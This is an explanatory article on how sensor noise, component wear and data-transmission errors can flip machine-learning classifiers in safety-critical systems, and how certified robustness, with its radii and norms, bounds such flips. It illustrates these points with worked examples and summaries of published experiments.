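# Sensor noise and input errors in safety-critical machine learning, and certified robustness as a remedy

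## What a classifier receives and what it means to certify its answer

A classifier is a program that takes in measurements and assigns them one class from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist" in a car, or "tumour" or "healthy tissue" in a medical scanner. Engineers now use machine-learning classifiers, mostly neural networks, in cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants, where a wrong answer can lead to injury. The measurements are never exact, and a small error in them sometimes changes the class. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that no error up to a stated size can change the class assigned to a given input.

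In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, without touching the phone in between. The same model labelled one picture "water bottle" and the other "bubble", although the two look identical to the naked eye.

### From the sensor to the action

When a self-driving car approaches a red traffic light, the elements of its camera sensor turn the incoming light into electrical charge and then into numbers. An image signal processor, a dedicated chip, corrects colours and lens distortion, fills in the colour values that each element did not record, and suppresses noise. The camera may then compress the picture before a cable or network carries it to the computer that runs the model. The model outputs a class, planning software uses it to choose a manoeuvre, and control software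 turns the manoeuvre into commands to the brakes, steering and motor. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), divides this chain into perception, planning and control, and describes how a perception error can end in sudden braking or a collision. A patient monitor or a turbine has different parts, but the steps follow much the same order.

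Errors enter this chain from three sources. Measurement noise is random variation between a sensor's repeated measurements of the same thing, and even new, expensive sensors have some. Poor or worn components, such as a cheap lens, an ageing detector or a loose contact, distort the signal, often in the same way from frame to frame. Transmission errors damage or delete data between the sensor and the model.

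Whatever its source, an input error affects the model through the perturbation, which is the difference between the input the model receives and the input an ideal measurement would have given. If x is the ideal input and δ the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. Some engineers instead add the error term later, at the output of perception. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats sensing and perception together as a box that outputs the true environment plus an error, and concentrates on random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias as the common forms of that error. This is convenient for designing the controller, which requires knowing how wrong the box's output can be, but it is less useful for examining the model itself because the error term already includes the model's mistakes.

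### Scores, margin and decision boundary

A classifier uses a function F to give every class a score for an input x, and its output f(x) is the class with the highest score. Suppose a network scores the traffic light 7.4 for "red", 5.1 for "amber" and 0.3 for "green". It outputs "red", and its margin, the highest score minus the second highest, is 2.3.

A perturbation shifts all the scores. If it shrinks the margin to zero, the input has reached the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the winning class changes. Scores usually change gradually as the input changes, but the class changes all at once, so a small perturbation can change the class of an input close to the boundary. A flip is a change in the output class caused by a perturbation that leaves the true class unchanged. It isn't a flip if the output changes because the light went from red to amber between two frames.

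Three norms are commonly used to measure how small a perturbation is. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed. For an ideal input of three readings, (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), the norms of three different perturbations are as follows.

| Perturbation | Possible cause | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 |
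|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | slight noise on every reading | 0.17 | 0.1 | 3 |
| (0.3, 0, −0.4) | two bad readings | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (0, 0, −0.9) | one dead sensor element | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The noise is the smallest of the three perturbations and the dead element the largest under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but the order is reversed under ℓ0. The choice of norm therefore determines which sensor faults count as minor. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and others, makes the general point that the metric is the analyst's choice rather than a property of the world, and that a good one is very hard to design for inputs with many dimensions.

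The margin is a difference between scores, and a large margin does not mean that the input is far from the decision boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, plots the margin of an ordinary image network, a ResNet-56, around one photograph. The margin starts at 10.2, which seems large, but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network designed so that its output changes slowly with its input keeps its answer on the same photograph out to a distance of at least 0.24.

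### Robustness at a point, and the proof of it

A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if it assigns the same class to every input within distance ε of x, that is, if f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. When the input consists of three readings, the set of inputs within that distance is a ball under ℓ2 and a cube under ℓ∞. When the input is a picture, the set is the corresponding shape in thousands of dimensions.

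*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, restates the definition as a minimization problem. For each rival class, the quantity to minimize over the set is the correct class's score minus the rival's. If the minimum is above zero for every rival, no input in the set can change the classifier's answer.

A certificate is a proof, or a statement with a known confidence level, that a classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set. The certified radius is the largest perturbation size, in a stated norm, for which the certificate holds at a given input. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties of this radius. It is sound if no input within it gets a different class, and complete if any larger radius would include an input that does. A radius must be sound, but if it is incomplete it only understates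 how stable the answer is.

For a linear classifier with two classes, one formula gives both properties. Such a classifier computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant, and picks the class by its sign. Its radius in the ℓ2 norm is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. With weights (3, 0, 4), constant −4 and readings (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), the sum is 1.5 + 3.6 − 4 = 1.1, the length of w is 5, and the radius is 0.22. The slight noise in the table has size 0.17, which is inside the radius, so it cannot flip the answer. The dead element lowers the sum to −2.5 and does flip it. The two bad readings amount to a perturbation of size 0.5, more than double the radius, but the sum only falls to 0.4 and the class stays the same. A perturbation of just over 0.22 would flip the class if it pointed straight at the boundary, lowering the first and third readings in the proportion 3 to 4. The radius is the distance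 at which the worst perturbation begins to change the answer, though most perturbations of that size do not change it.

Neural networks have no such formula, and the radii that certifiers compute for them are usually smaller than the true ones. Li and colleagues point out that when a method fails to certify an input, either the answer is unstable there or the method is too loose to prove it stable. A verifier that always settles the question is called complete, but complete verification requires too much computation for large networks. Even when a proof is correct on paper, the program that implements it can introduce errors. Jin and colleagues found that rounding in computer arithmetic can make the computed radius slightly too large, and they constructed inputs inside the claimed radius that flipped the answer.

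In operation, the certifier has only the received input, not the ideal one. The certificate can still cover the ideal input because distance is symmetric. If the received input has a certified radius of 0.22 and the sensor error is smaller than that, the ideal input lies within the radius, and the model would have given it the same class. Establishing that the sensor error was smaller than 0.22 requires knowledge of the sensor, because the certificate cannot show this.

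### Robust, certifiable, correct

A classifier can have any one of these three properties without the others, though people often confuse them. Brau and colleagues give the example of a model trained on heavily altered copies of its training pictures. Such a model may be robust but not certifiable, meaning that its answers are very hard to change but there is no way to prove it. By their account, the best models of this sort classify 74% of pictures correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, but none of that accuracy is proven.

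The linear classifier above shows the opposite case. We can always compute its exact radius, but for an input whose weighted sum is 0.01 the radius is 0.002, and almost any noise exceeds that. The answer is certifiable but not robust in any useful sense, though the certificate at least shows this weakness.

An answer can also be stable and wrong, because the definition of robustness does not refer to the true class. If the model takes a cyclist for a road sign, a certificate proves that it will keep doing so throughout the neighbourhood of that input. A subtler problem arises when the radius is so large that the true class changes inside it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a certificate for 87% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. This radius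 lets every pixel move by 40% of the range from black to white, which is enough to redraw the digit. When the researchers altered digits by hand within this limit, people gave 88% of the altered images a new label, and the model agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images. The certificates were valid, but the model kept its answer on images where it should have changed it. A larger radius is therefore better only until the perturbations it allows can change the true class.

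Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy combines correctness and stability. At a given radius, it is the share of the same inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also carry a certificate for that radius. It can never exceed clean accuracy, and it falls as the radius grows. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a network with a clean accuracy of 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 58.8% at twice that radius and 43.3% at three times. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the paper's best network reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. That radius is small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each on a scale of 0 to 255, and an error of this size spread evenly over all of them changes each number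 by about two thirds of a step.

Computing either figure requires a test set labeled with the true classes. A car on the road has no such labels, so the system can at best compute a radius for the current image. Earlier tests provide only a statistical estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Worst cases without an attacker

Most of this theory grew out of computer security, where an attacker searches for the most damaging perturbation. Brau and colleagues keep the word "attack" for convenience but remark that their argument does not depend on intent. A perturbation that changes the classifier's answer has the same effect whether it comes from a saboteur or a failing amplifier. Cidon and colleagues attribute most of the instability in many applications to ordinary variation in hardware and software.

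The main argument for proof over testing is that there are too many possible perturbations to test. If each of the 3,072 values in a small picture could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would already be more than 10^1465 versions, and no test campaign could cover more than a negligible fraction of them. Testing a sample would be enough if the faults in service resembled those in the test, but a worn part may produce errors of a kind that the test engineers did not simulate. A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, whatever its cause.

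Safety engineers have a reason to care about robustness apart from security. The white paper by Delseny and colleagues excludes cybersecurity from its scope and still names robustness as one of seven main challenges for machine learning in certified systems. (In the white paper, "certification" applies to a whole system that contains machine learning and does not necessarily involve an outside authority. It is different from a mathematical proof about one input.) The aviation software standard DO-178C already addresses how far a program continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs. Average accuracy over a data set does not measure this, and the white paper rejects it as a sufficient criterion.

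One objection to worst-case guarantees is that they are pessimistic. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, hold that random uncertainty is often the better model of reality, and Brau and colleagues accept that random perturbations are rarely damaging unless they are large. Delseny and colleagues, who prefer provable guarantees, add that the bounds can be too conservative to be practical. The objection has merit because a certificate is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so an input that fails certification may still keep its class under all the noise its sensor produces. However, a developer who considers only random noise loses protection against errors that are not random, and worn components produce many of those.

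There are three main ways to obtain a certificate. A verifier computes bounds on a trained network's scores over the whole set of perturbed inputs and checks that the winning class stays ahead throughout. Designers can instead build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate, called the Lipschitz constant, and divide the margin by that rate (and, for the ℓ2 norm, by √2) to get a radius. Randomised smoothing runs an existing model on many copies of the input with random noise added, outputs the most common class and derives a radius from the size of its lead. This radius holds at a confidence level the user sets in advance.

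## Noise, wear and low-quality components in sensors

A certified radius is useful only to someone who knows the size and form of the sensor's errors. Camera noise is the best understood, because most of it follows from the physics of the sensor.

### From light to a number

*Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes how each stage in a CMOS sensor, the type in most current cameras, adds its own error to the signal. During the exposure, photons strike a pixel and release electrons in the silicon. Circuits turn the collected charge into a voltage and amplify it, and a converter rounds the voltage to a whole number.

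Shot noise comes from the random arrival of photons. Two exposures of the same steady light therefore rarely collect the same number of electrons. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average has a standard deviation of √N. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) derives from this that even a perfect sensor cannot have a signal-to-noise ratio above √N. This limit rises only if the pixel collects more light.

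Read noise comes from the electronics and stays about the same at any light level. It includes the effects of heat in the circuits and of electrons that appear without any light. Quantisation noise is the rounding error of the analogue-to-digital converter. If one step of the converter corresponds to q electrons, the error is uniformly distributed between −q/2 and q/2 and has a variance of q²/12.

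The three errors are independent, so their variances add up. With r for the read noise, the variance of a pixel in electrons is

σ² = N + r² + q²/12

The industry association EMVA publishes standard 1288 for measuring these quantities in cameras whose output is proportional to the light. *Hyperspectral near infrared imaging using a tunable spectral phasor* (2024) gives the standard's noise formula in units of the camera's output, and dividing it by the square of the gain produces the version above. Amplification multiplies the signal and the earlier noise equally, so it only helps against rounding, because each step of the converter corresponds to fewer electrons at a higher gain.

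The table compares two pixels in an example sensor, one in full light and one receiving a hundredth of that light. Each pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 5 electrons. The sensor's 12-bit converter has a step of about 2.4 electrons.

| | Bright pixel | Dim pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons collected (N) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Variance from shot noise | 10,000 | 100 |
| Variance from read noise | 25 | 25 |
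| Variance from rounding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation, in electrons | 100 | 11 |
| Noise as a share of the pixel's own signal | 1% | 11% |
| Noise in grey levels, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Noise in grey levels after a sixteenfold gain | pixel saturates | 4.6 |

In a daylight picture, the dim pixel is almost black and its noise is invisible. At night, the camera raises the gain sixteenfold to get a usable picture. The same 100 electrons then appear as grey level 41, with a standard deviation of 4.6 levels.

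The formula also shows that a cheap sensor's higher read noise matters mostly in dim light. If the read noise is 20 electrons instead of 5, the noise of the bright pixel rises only from 100 to 102 electrons, but the noise of the dim pixel doubles to 22 electrons, or about 9 grey levels after the gain. A developer who compares the two sensors only in daylight will therefore see almost no difference between them.

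Real noise departs from this simple model in low light. Wei and colleagues measured read noise with long tails, meaning that large errors occur more often than they would under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They also found that its average was no longer zero and differed between the colour channels, which tints the picture. Row noise adds the same random offset to every pixel in a row, producing horizontal stripes. A test that adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel does not reproduce any of these effects.

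### What the image processor does to the noise

Apart from effects such as row noise, the errors of neighbouring pixels in the raw data are independent. The image signal processor makes them dependent, mainly by reconstructing colour. A pixel can only measure brightness, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, called the Bayer filter, and each pixel records one colour. The processor estimates the two missing values from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) explains that this interpolation carries noise from one pixel to the next.

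A simple demosaicing method fills in a missing green value with the average of the four green pixels around it. An error in any one of the four carries over into the estimate, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.5. Two estimated pixels that touch at a corner share two of their four neighbours, so their errors also have a correlation of 0.5. These correlations turn fine grain into blotches several pixels wide. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) also reports strong correlation between the colour channels, and notes that the blotchy component requires stronger filtering than independent noise.

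Later stages alter the noise further. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists colour transformations, tone mapping (which brightens dark areas more than light ones) and compression. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so rounding within a block affects all 64 pixels. According to *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024), the noise is heavily correlated after the full pipeline, and pixel values are no longer proportional to the number of photons.

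Correlation between pixel errors matters to a classifier because the early layers of most image networks compute weighted sums over small patches, and summing cancels independent errors much better than correlated ones. The average of four pixels has half the noise of a single pixel if the noise is independent, but 79% of it if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. A network can therefore seem more stable in a test with independent noise than it is with a real camera whose noise is correlated but nominally just as strong.

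### One scene, five phones

The water bottle labeled a "bubble" came from a larger experiment by Cidon and colleagues. They mounted five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and cheaper models from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones photographed each picture from five angles. The researchers ran all 68,125 photos through the same network, MobileNetV2, with the same weights.

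Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but this figure alone understates how much the choice of phone matters. For 14 to 17% of the images, at least one phone's photo was classified correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. Cidon and colleagues call this share instability. They leave out images on which every phone's photo was misclassified, even if the wrong answers differed, so the share of images with any disagreement must be higher.

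They then looked for the cause by processing raw photos from the Samsung and the iPhone in different ways.

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0 to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9 to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image processor (two programs as stand-ins) | 49.96 and 54.75% | 14.11% |

ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop stood in for the phones' own image processors, which were not accessible. Based on the figures for the two programs, about 9.5% of the images were classified correctly only after processing with ImageMagick, and 4.7% only after processing with Photoshop.

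The instability rates in the table add up to far more than the 14 to 17% in the full experiment, so they are not separate parts of that total. This is probably because many of the same fragile images change class whatever the disturbance. The network's low confidence on most unstable images, whether its answer was right or wrong, supports this explanation. On some unstable images, however, it was very confident with one phone's photo and unsure with the other's. A confidence threshold would therefore catch many of the unstable answers, but not all.

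The phones' chips and operating systems contributed almost nothing to the disagreement. When the researchers loaded identical files onto five other phones, 0.64% of the answers differed. They traced this to how the phones decode JPEG files, and the disagreement disappeared with PNG files.

To reduce instability, Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned the network on pairs of images. The usual training loss penalises wrong answers, and they added a term that penalises differences between the network's representations of the two images. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos left an instability of 7.22% between Samsung and iPhone. Pairing every Samsung photo with its iPhone counterpart reduced this to 3.91%, and using only ten iPhone photos per class did nearly as well, at 4.22%. Random changes of hue, contrast, brightness and compression, which require no iPhone photos, gave 4.52% with a slightly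 different form of the loss. The paper's abstract reports a 75% reduction, which seems to be measured from the network before any fine-tuning. The best result is a 46% reduction compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Two other remedies helped less or suit fewer uses. Only two of the five phones could supply raw images, and converting those images with the same program lowered instability by 11.5% on average. Counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top three lowered instability by about 30%, which may be enough for a photo search but not for a braking system, which has to act on one answer.

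### Exposure settings

The phones chose their own exposure, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of exposure. Baek, Park and colleagues varied it deliberately in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). They showed 2,000 pictures from a standard test set on a screen in a dark room and photographed them under different combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, with the ceiling lights on or off. The resulting data set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photos.

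ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly, but only 32.2% of photos taken with automatic exposure and 80.1% of those taken with the best manual setting. The accuracy of DINOv2-g, a much larger network trained on far more data, fell less, from 94.7% on the originals to 84.3% with automatic exposure. Some manual settings produced pictures so dark or so bright that little of the object was left, and no classifier could be expected to recognise it. Errors on photos taken with automatic exposure are harder to excuse, because most cameras use that setting. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, but some of the photos that ResNet-50 classified best were so pale that a person would struggle to make out the object.

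The same study tested whether training on artificial distortions prepares a network for real ones. Training with two popular methods of digital distortion raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of digitally degraded photographs, from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on the real camera photos fell slightly, from 49.6% to 49.1%. Training on real photos taken under varied settings raised accuracy on the camera photos to 55.8%. Training on simulated noise may therefore not prepare a model for the noise of a real sensor.

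Because screens emit light and most objects only reflect it, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, repeated the experiment with printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, for a total of 192,000 photos. Averaged over twelve networks, accuracy was 90.7% on the original pictures and 34.2% on photos taken with automatic exposure. Photographing the scene with 27 settings and keeping the photo on which the network is most confident raised the average to 59.8%. One fixed setting, chosen with hindsight, did almost as well (58.3%), so most of the gain came from avoiding bad exposures rather than from adapting to each scene. Taking all 27 photos requires 2.4 seconds, far too long for a moving car. A faster selection takes 0.16 seconds, but for ResNet-18, a small network, it lowered accuracy on the printed pictures from 34.6% to 25.1%.

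### Worn and broken cameras

The cameras discussed so far were all in working order. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) studied what happens when a vehicle's camera fails. They used failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method that lists how each part of a device can fail and what follows. They divided the camera into five components and identified 26 failures.

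| Component | Failures |
|---|---|
| Lens | wrong brightness, blur, scratched or broken glass, broken vibration reduction, dirt, flare, rain |
| Lens and camera body | condensation, ice, heat, sand, salt water, fresh water, wind |
| Camera body | electrical overload |
| Bayer filter | missing or failed colour filter |
| Image sensor | banding (parallel stripes), bright lines, dead pixels, dust spots |
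| Image signal processor | no output at all, or a missing correction for chromatic aberration, demosaicing, lens distortion, noise or sharpness |

They left out failures that produce no picture, which a system can easily detect, and some that were too rare or too varied to simulate. For the rest, they wrote software that adds the damage to a picture at different strengths, with 130 configurations. They applied these to street scenes from KITTI, a collection of images recorded from a car in Karlsruhe, and ran six object detectors on the damaged pictures. A detector labels each car and draws a box around it. Its score, average precision, combines how many cars it finds with how many of its boxes are right. The table shows the range across the four detectors that use a single camera.

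| Failure | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 86 to 89% |
| Dirt, average of 36 patterns | 84 to 88% |
| Scratches, average of 16 patterns | 82 to 87% |
| Rain, average of 5 patterns | 67 to 74% |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration, mildest version | 23 to 56% |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration, strongest version | 1 to 14% |
| Missing Bayer filter | below 10% |

Banding and dead pixels did the least harm. At worst, one detector fell from 88% to 84% with 500 dead pixels. The most harmful failures were loss of the colour filter, strong changes of brightness, heavy blur, ice and chromatic aberration, in which the lens bends colours by different amounts and leaves coloured fringes around objects. No detector scored above 60% at a level of blur where a person could still see the vehicles. Some rain patterns were also worse than the average, and the worst reduced the four detectors' scores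 to between 21% and 41%.

The other two detectors compare the views of two cameras, and the researchers damaged only one view. The undamaged view helped against flare and rain, but not with locating cars in three dimensions under chromatic aberration, where one detector's score fell from 71% to about 1%.

Ceccarelli and Secci also tested 17 of the configurations in a driving simulator, where a trained driving program steered using a single front camera. They simulated 2,700 runs, 150 for each configuration and 150 without any failure, for a total of about 80 hours of driving. With clean images, the car had 4 collisions in 150 runs. It had 5 with a single dead pixel and 6 with banding. Black images, blur, strong noise, condensation and a broken lens led to the worst results, and most collisions happened in turns. The program's training had included blurred and noisy images, but this was evidently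 not enough to make it robust to them.

A broken lens is a mild fault for most of the detectors but one of the worst for the driving program, so the harm depends on the software as well as the fault. The researchers had no data on how often each failure occurs, so they measured only severity and could not rank the failures by risk. Frequency matters to such a ranking because a disastrous fault like a missing Bayer filter is presumably rare, while dirt, which is harmless on average, is found on every car.

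### Sensors other than cameras

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of laser pulses. A dark or distant surface may return too little light, leaving that point missing from the data. Radar can receive the same echo by two paths and show an object that isn't there. On an electrocardiogram, the patient's breathing moves the electrodes and makes the baseline wander, and a loose electrode can drive the amplifier to its limit. As temperature and pressure sensors in industrial plants age, their readings tend to drift from the true value over months.

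Among sensor faults, a bias is a constant offset, and drift is an offset that grows with time. Saturation, also called trimming, cuts off every value beyond a limit. Dropout is the loss of readings, and a stuck sensor repeats one value. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz et al., 2026) compares two earlier fault catalogues, one for aerospace sensors and one for wireless sensor networks, and finds largely the same faults in both. The type of fault depends on the sensor's physical principle rather than on the industry that uses the sensor.

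Noise and bias of equal size can have very different effects. Suppose a sensor delivers 120 readings, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.5. The ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation is about 5.5, the same as for a constant bias of 0.5. A model that averages the readings reduces the noise to about 0.05 but leaves the bias at 0.5.

Brandt and colleagues built MuViS-C, a benchmark for such faults. It covers virtual sensing, which uses easily measured quantities to estimate one that is harder to measure, such as heart rate from the sensors in a wristband or tyre temperature from a car's speed and steering. The output is a number rather than a class, so errors differ only in size. The benchmark has nine data sets from six fields. Each test damages one input channel with one of ten faults, at one of twenty levels of severity. At the highest level, a bias is three standard deviations of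 the channel's normal values.

The main measure is the average error with faults divided by the error without them. Among six standard models, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had the lowest ratio across the data sets, 1.28. ModernTCN, a neural network, was the most accurate on clean data but had the highest ratio, 2.11. A high ratio does not always mean a large error, however. In heart rate estimation, ModernTCN's error more than doubled under faults but was still the lowest of all the models, because its error without faults was so small. The effect of faults also varied greatly between fields. Faults at least doubled every model's error in estimating a battery's charge, but hardly affected most models in a simulated chemical plant.

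Stuck sensors harmed predictions the most, and a soft form of saturation harmed them the least. Under at least one fault, each of the six models did worse than a rule that ignores the sensors and always predicts the average. On several data sets this happened at the lowest severity tested. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a sensor stuck near its average value counts as a mild fault on this severity scale even though it no longer provides any information.

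Three training methods made one of the neural networks more robust, but all three increased its error on clean data. The best of them trains the network on worst-case perturbations and lowered its ratio from 1.72 to 1.25. Another method switches off whole channels at random during training. If the system identifies the failed sensor and replaces its readings with their average, this method lowers the ratio to 1.03, which is almost no loss. Identifying the failed sensor is difficult because a biased or drifting sensor can keep producing values that look normal. The benchmark damages only one channel at a time, whereas a failing power supply or a hard knock may affect several at once.

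## Errors introduced during data transmission

A correct measurement can still be damaged on its way from the sensor to the model, as it passes through cables or radio links, network equipment and memory chips. Electrical interference or a weak radio signal can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. An overloaded network drops some packets, the blocks into which a sender divides its data, and delivers others late or out of order. A stalled camera program may deliver the same picture repeatedly, a fault known as a frozen frame. A hardware or software fault can attach the wrong label to a correct value, so that the receiver reads an altitude as a speed.

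Sensor noise changes every value a little. A transmission error usually leaves most values exact and changes a few of them a great deal.

### Flipped bits

An ordinary colour image stores each brightness value, from 0 to 255, in eight bits numbered 0 to 7. Flipping bit k raises or lowers the value by 2^k.

| Flipped bit | Change in grey levels (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) | Share of the range | Values changed (ℓ0) |
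|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3% | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 13% | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 25% | 1 |
| 7 | 128 | 50% | 1 |

A single flipped bit is as small as a perturbation can be under ℓ0, because it changes only one value, but a flip of the top bit moves that value by half its range, or 128 grey levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 4.6 grey levels, like that of the dim pixel at night, has an ℓ2 norm of about 1,800 grey levels if it affects all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. That is 14 times the ℓ2 norm of the top-bit flip, even though the flip changes its one value by 28 standard deviations of the noise.

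Hu and colleagues used a radius of 36/255 for ImageNet, which corresponds to 36 grey levels. A certificate for that radius covers a single flip of any bit from 0 to 5, but not of bit 6 or 7. It also does not cover two flips of bit 5 in different values, because their combined ℓ2 norm is 45.

How often a received image contains wrong bits depends on the residual bit error rate, the share of bits still wrong after the link's error correction. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits. At a rate of one in a million, an image contains 1.2 errors on average, and about 70% of images contain at least one. At one in a billion, a stream of 30 images a second contains an error about every 28 seconds, and an error in the most significant bit of a colour value about every four minutes.

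Most of these errors are probably harmless. The detectors that Ceccarelli and Secci tested lost at most four percentage points with 500 dead pixels, and one wrong value damages an image far less than that. But a camera in continuous use takes 2.6 million images a day, so a rare harmful flip has many chances to occur.

Compression makes a single flipped bit more serious. JPEG files use short codes for common patterns and long codes for rare ones, and the decoder can only find the start of a code by reading the one before it. One wrong bit can make it misjudge the length of a code and misread what follows. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling*, damaged about 12% of the bytes in JPEG files, chosen at random. A standard decoder could still produce a picture from only about 0.5% of the files when they flipped one bit in each chosen byte, and from about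 1% when they deleted the bytes instead. The bit-flip test was extreme, with roughly 15,000 times as many wrong bits as a link with an error rate of one in a million.

Some newer compression methods use neural networks, and *On the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Image Compression to Bit-Flip Errors* (2026) shows examples in which one wrong bit in 10,000 left pictures that no longer resembled the originals. The paper's own method encodes the parts of a picture independently, so each error affects only a small part of the picture. The tests used independent bit flips, but the paper notes that errors on real links may come in bursts.

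Errors in memory can also repeat. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) examined memory chips running at reduced voltage to save energy, and on one of them about 45% of the errors were persistent. Successive frames stored in such memory could have the same bits wrong. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, try to counter errors in a model's stored weights through training. Those errors are a different problem because they alter the classifier rather than its input.

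### Lost, late and frozen data

An uncompressed 224 × 224 colour image fills 101 packets of 1,500 bytes. If the network loses 1% of packets independently, 36% of images arrive complete. One missing packet removes 500 pixels, just over two rows. If those pixels were mid-grey and the receiver replaces them with black, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is about 5,000 grey levels, nearly 140 times the certified radius of 36.

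When a compressed image loses a packet, the damage depends on what the packet contained. The system in *Semantic Communication Enabling Robust Edge Intelligence for Time-Critical IoT Applications* (2022) fits the average brightness of every block in a picture into two packets, so losing one affects half the picture. Compressed video mostly stores changes from one frame to the next, so damage to one frame carries over to later frames. *Lost in Transmission* (2022) found that a program tracking an object through a video did worse as packet loss increased and as the video got longer.

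A late packet may be as useless as a lost one, because data that arrive after the model has run cannot affect its output. At 30 images a second, a new image is due every 33 milliseconds. The problem is worse when cars share sensor data by radio. According to *CooperScene* (2026), loss and delay on these links vary from moment to moment with the cars' movement, interference and competition for the channel, and both lower detection accuracy even when there is enough bandwidth. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes the receiving car's reconstruction of the other car's data as partly missing and partly out of date.

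A frozen frame is harder to notice because every pixel in it is a real measurement. The perturbation is the difference between the old scene and the present one, and it may be large in all three norms. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7 metres during a freeze of half a second. A pedestrian who steps into the road in that time is missing from the frame. The receiver cannot detect this from the frame's image alone, so it needs a time stamp or a frame counter.

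Dropped frames can also disrupt software that tracks objects over time. *ADPerf* (2025) examined a case in which a driving program deleted obstacles from its records after failing to detect them for more than a second. When the obstacles reappeared, the program treated them as new and predicted their paths poorly because it had no record of their past positions. The car then replanned its route so often that it stopped responding normally.

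### Detecting and correcting errors

The simplest check is a parity bit, which the sender sets so that the number of ones in a message is always odd (or always even). This detects a single flipped bit but misses two. A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, catches many more errors. The sender computes a short number from the whole packet and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. With a 32-bit CRC, thoroughly scrambled data pass by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases. A link that scrambled one packet every second would let one through about every 136 years.

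These checks only detect damage. To correct it, the sender has to add enough redundancy for the receiver to work out the original data. The simplest error-correcting code sends every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the vote is wrong with a probability of about 3p². At p = one in a million, this reduces the 1.2 errors per image to one error every two and a half hours at 30 images a second. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a burst can corrupt two copies of the same bit and make the vote wrong. Practical codes need far fewer extra bits, but they too can correct only a limited number of errors. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the codes in memory chips typically cannot correct several flipped bits at once.

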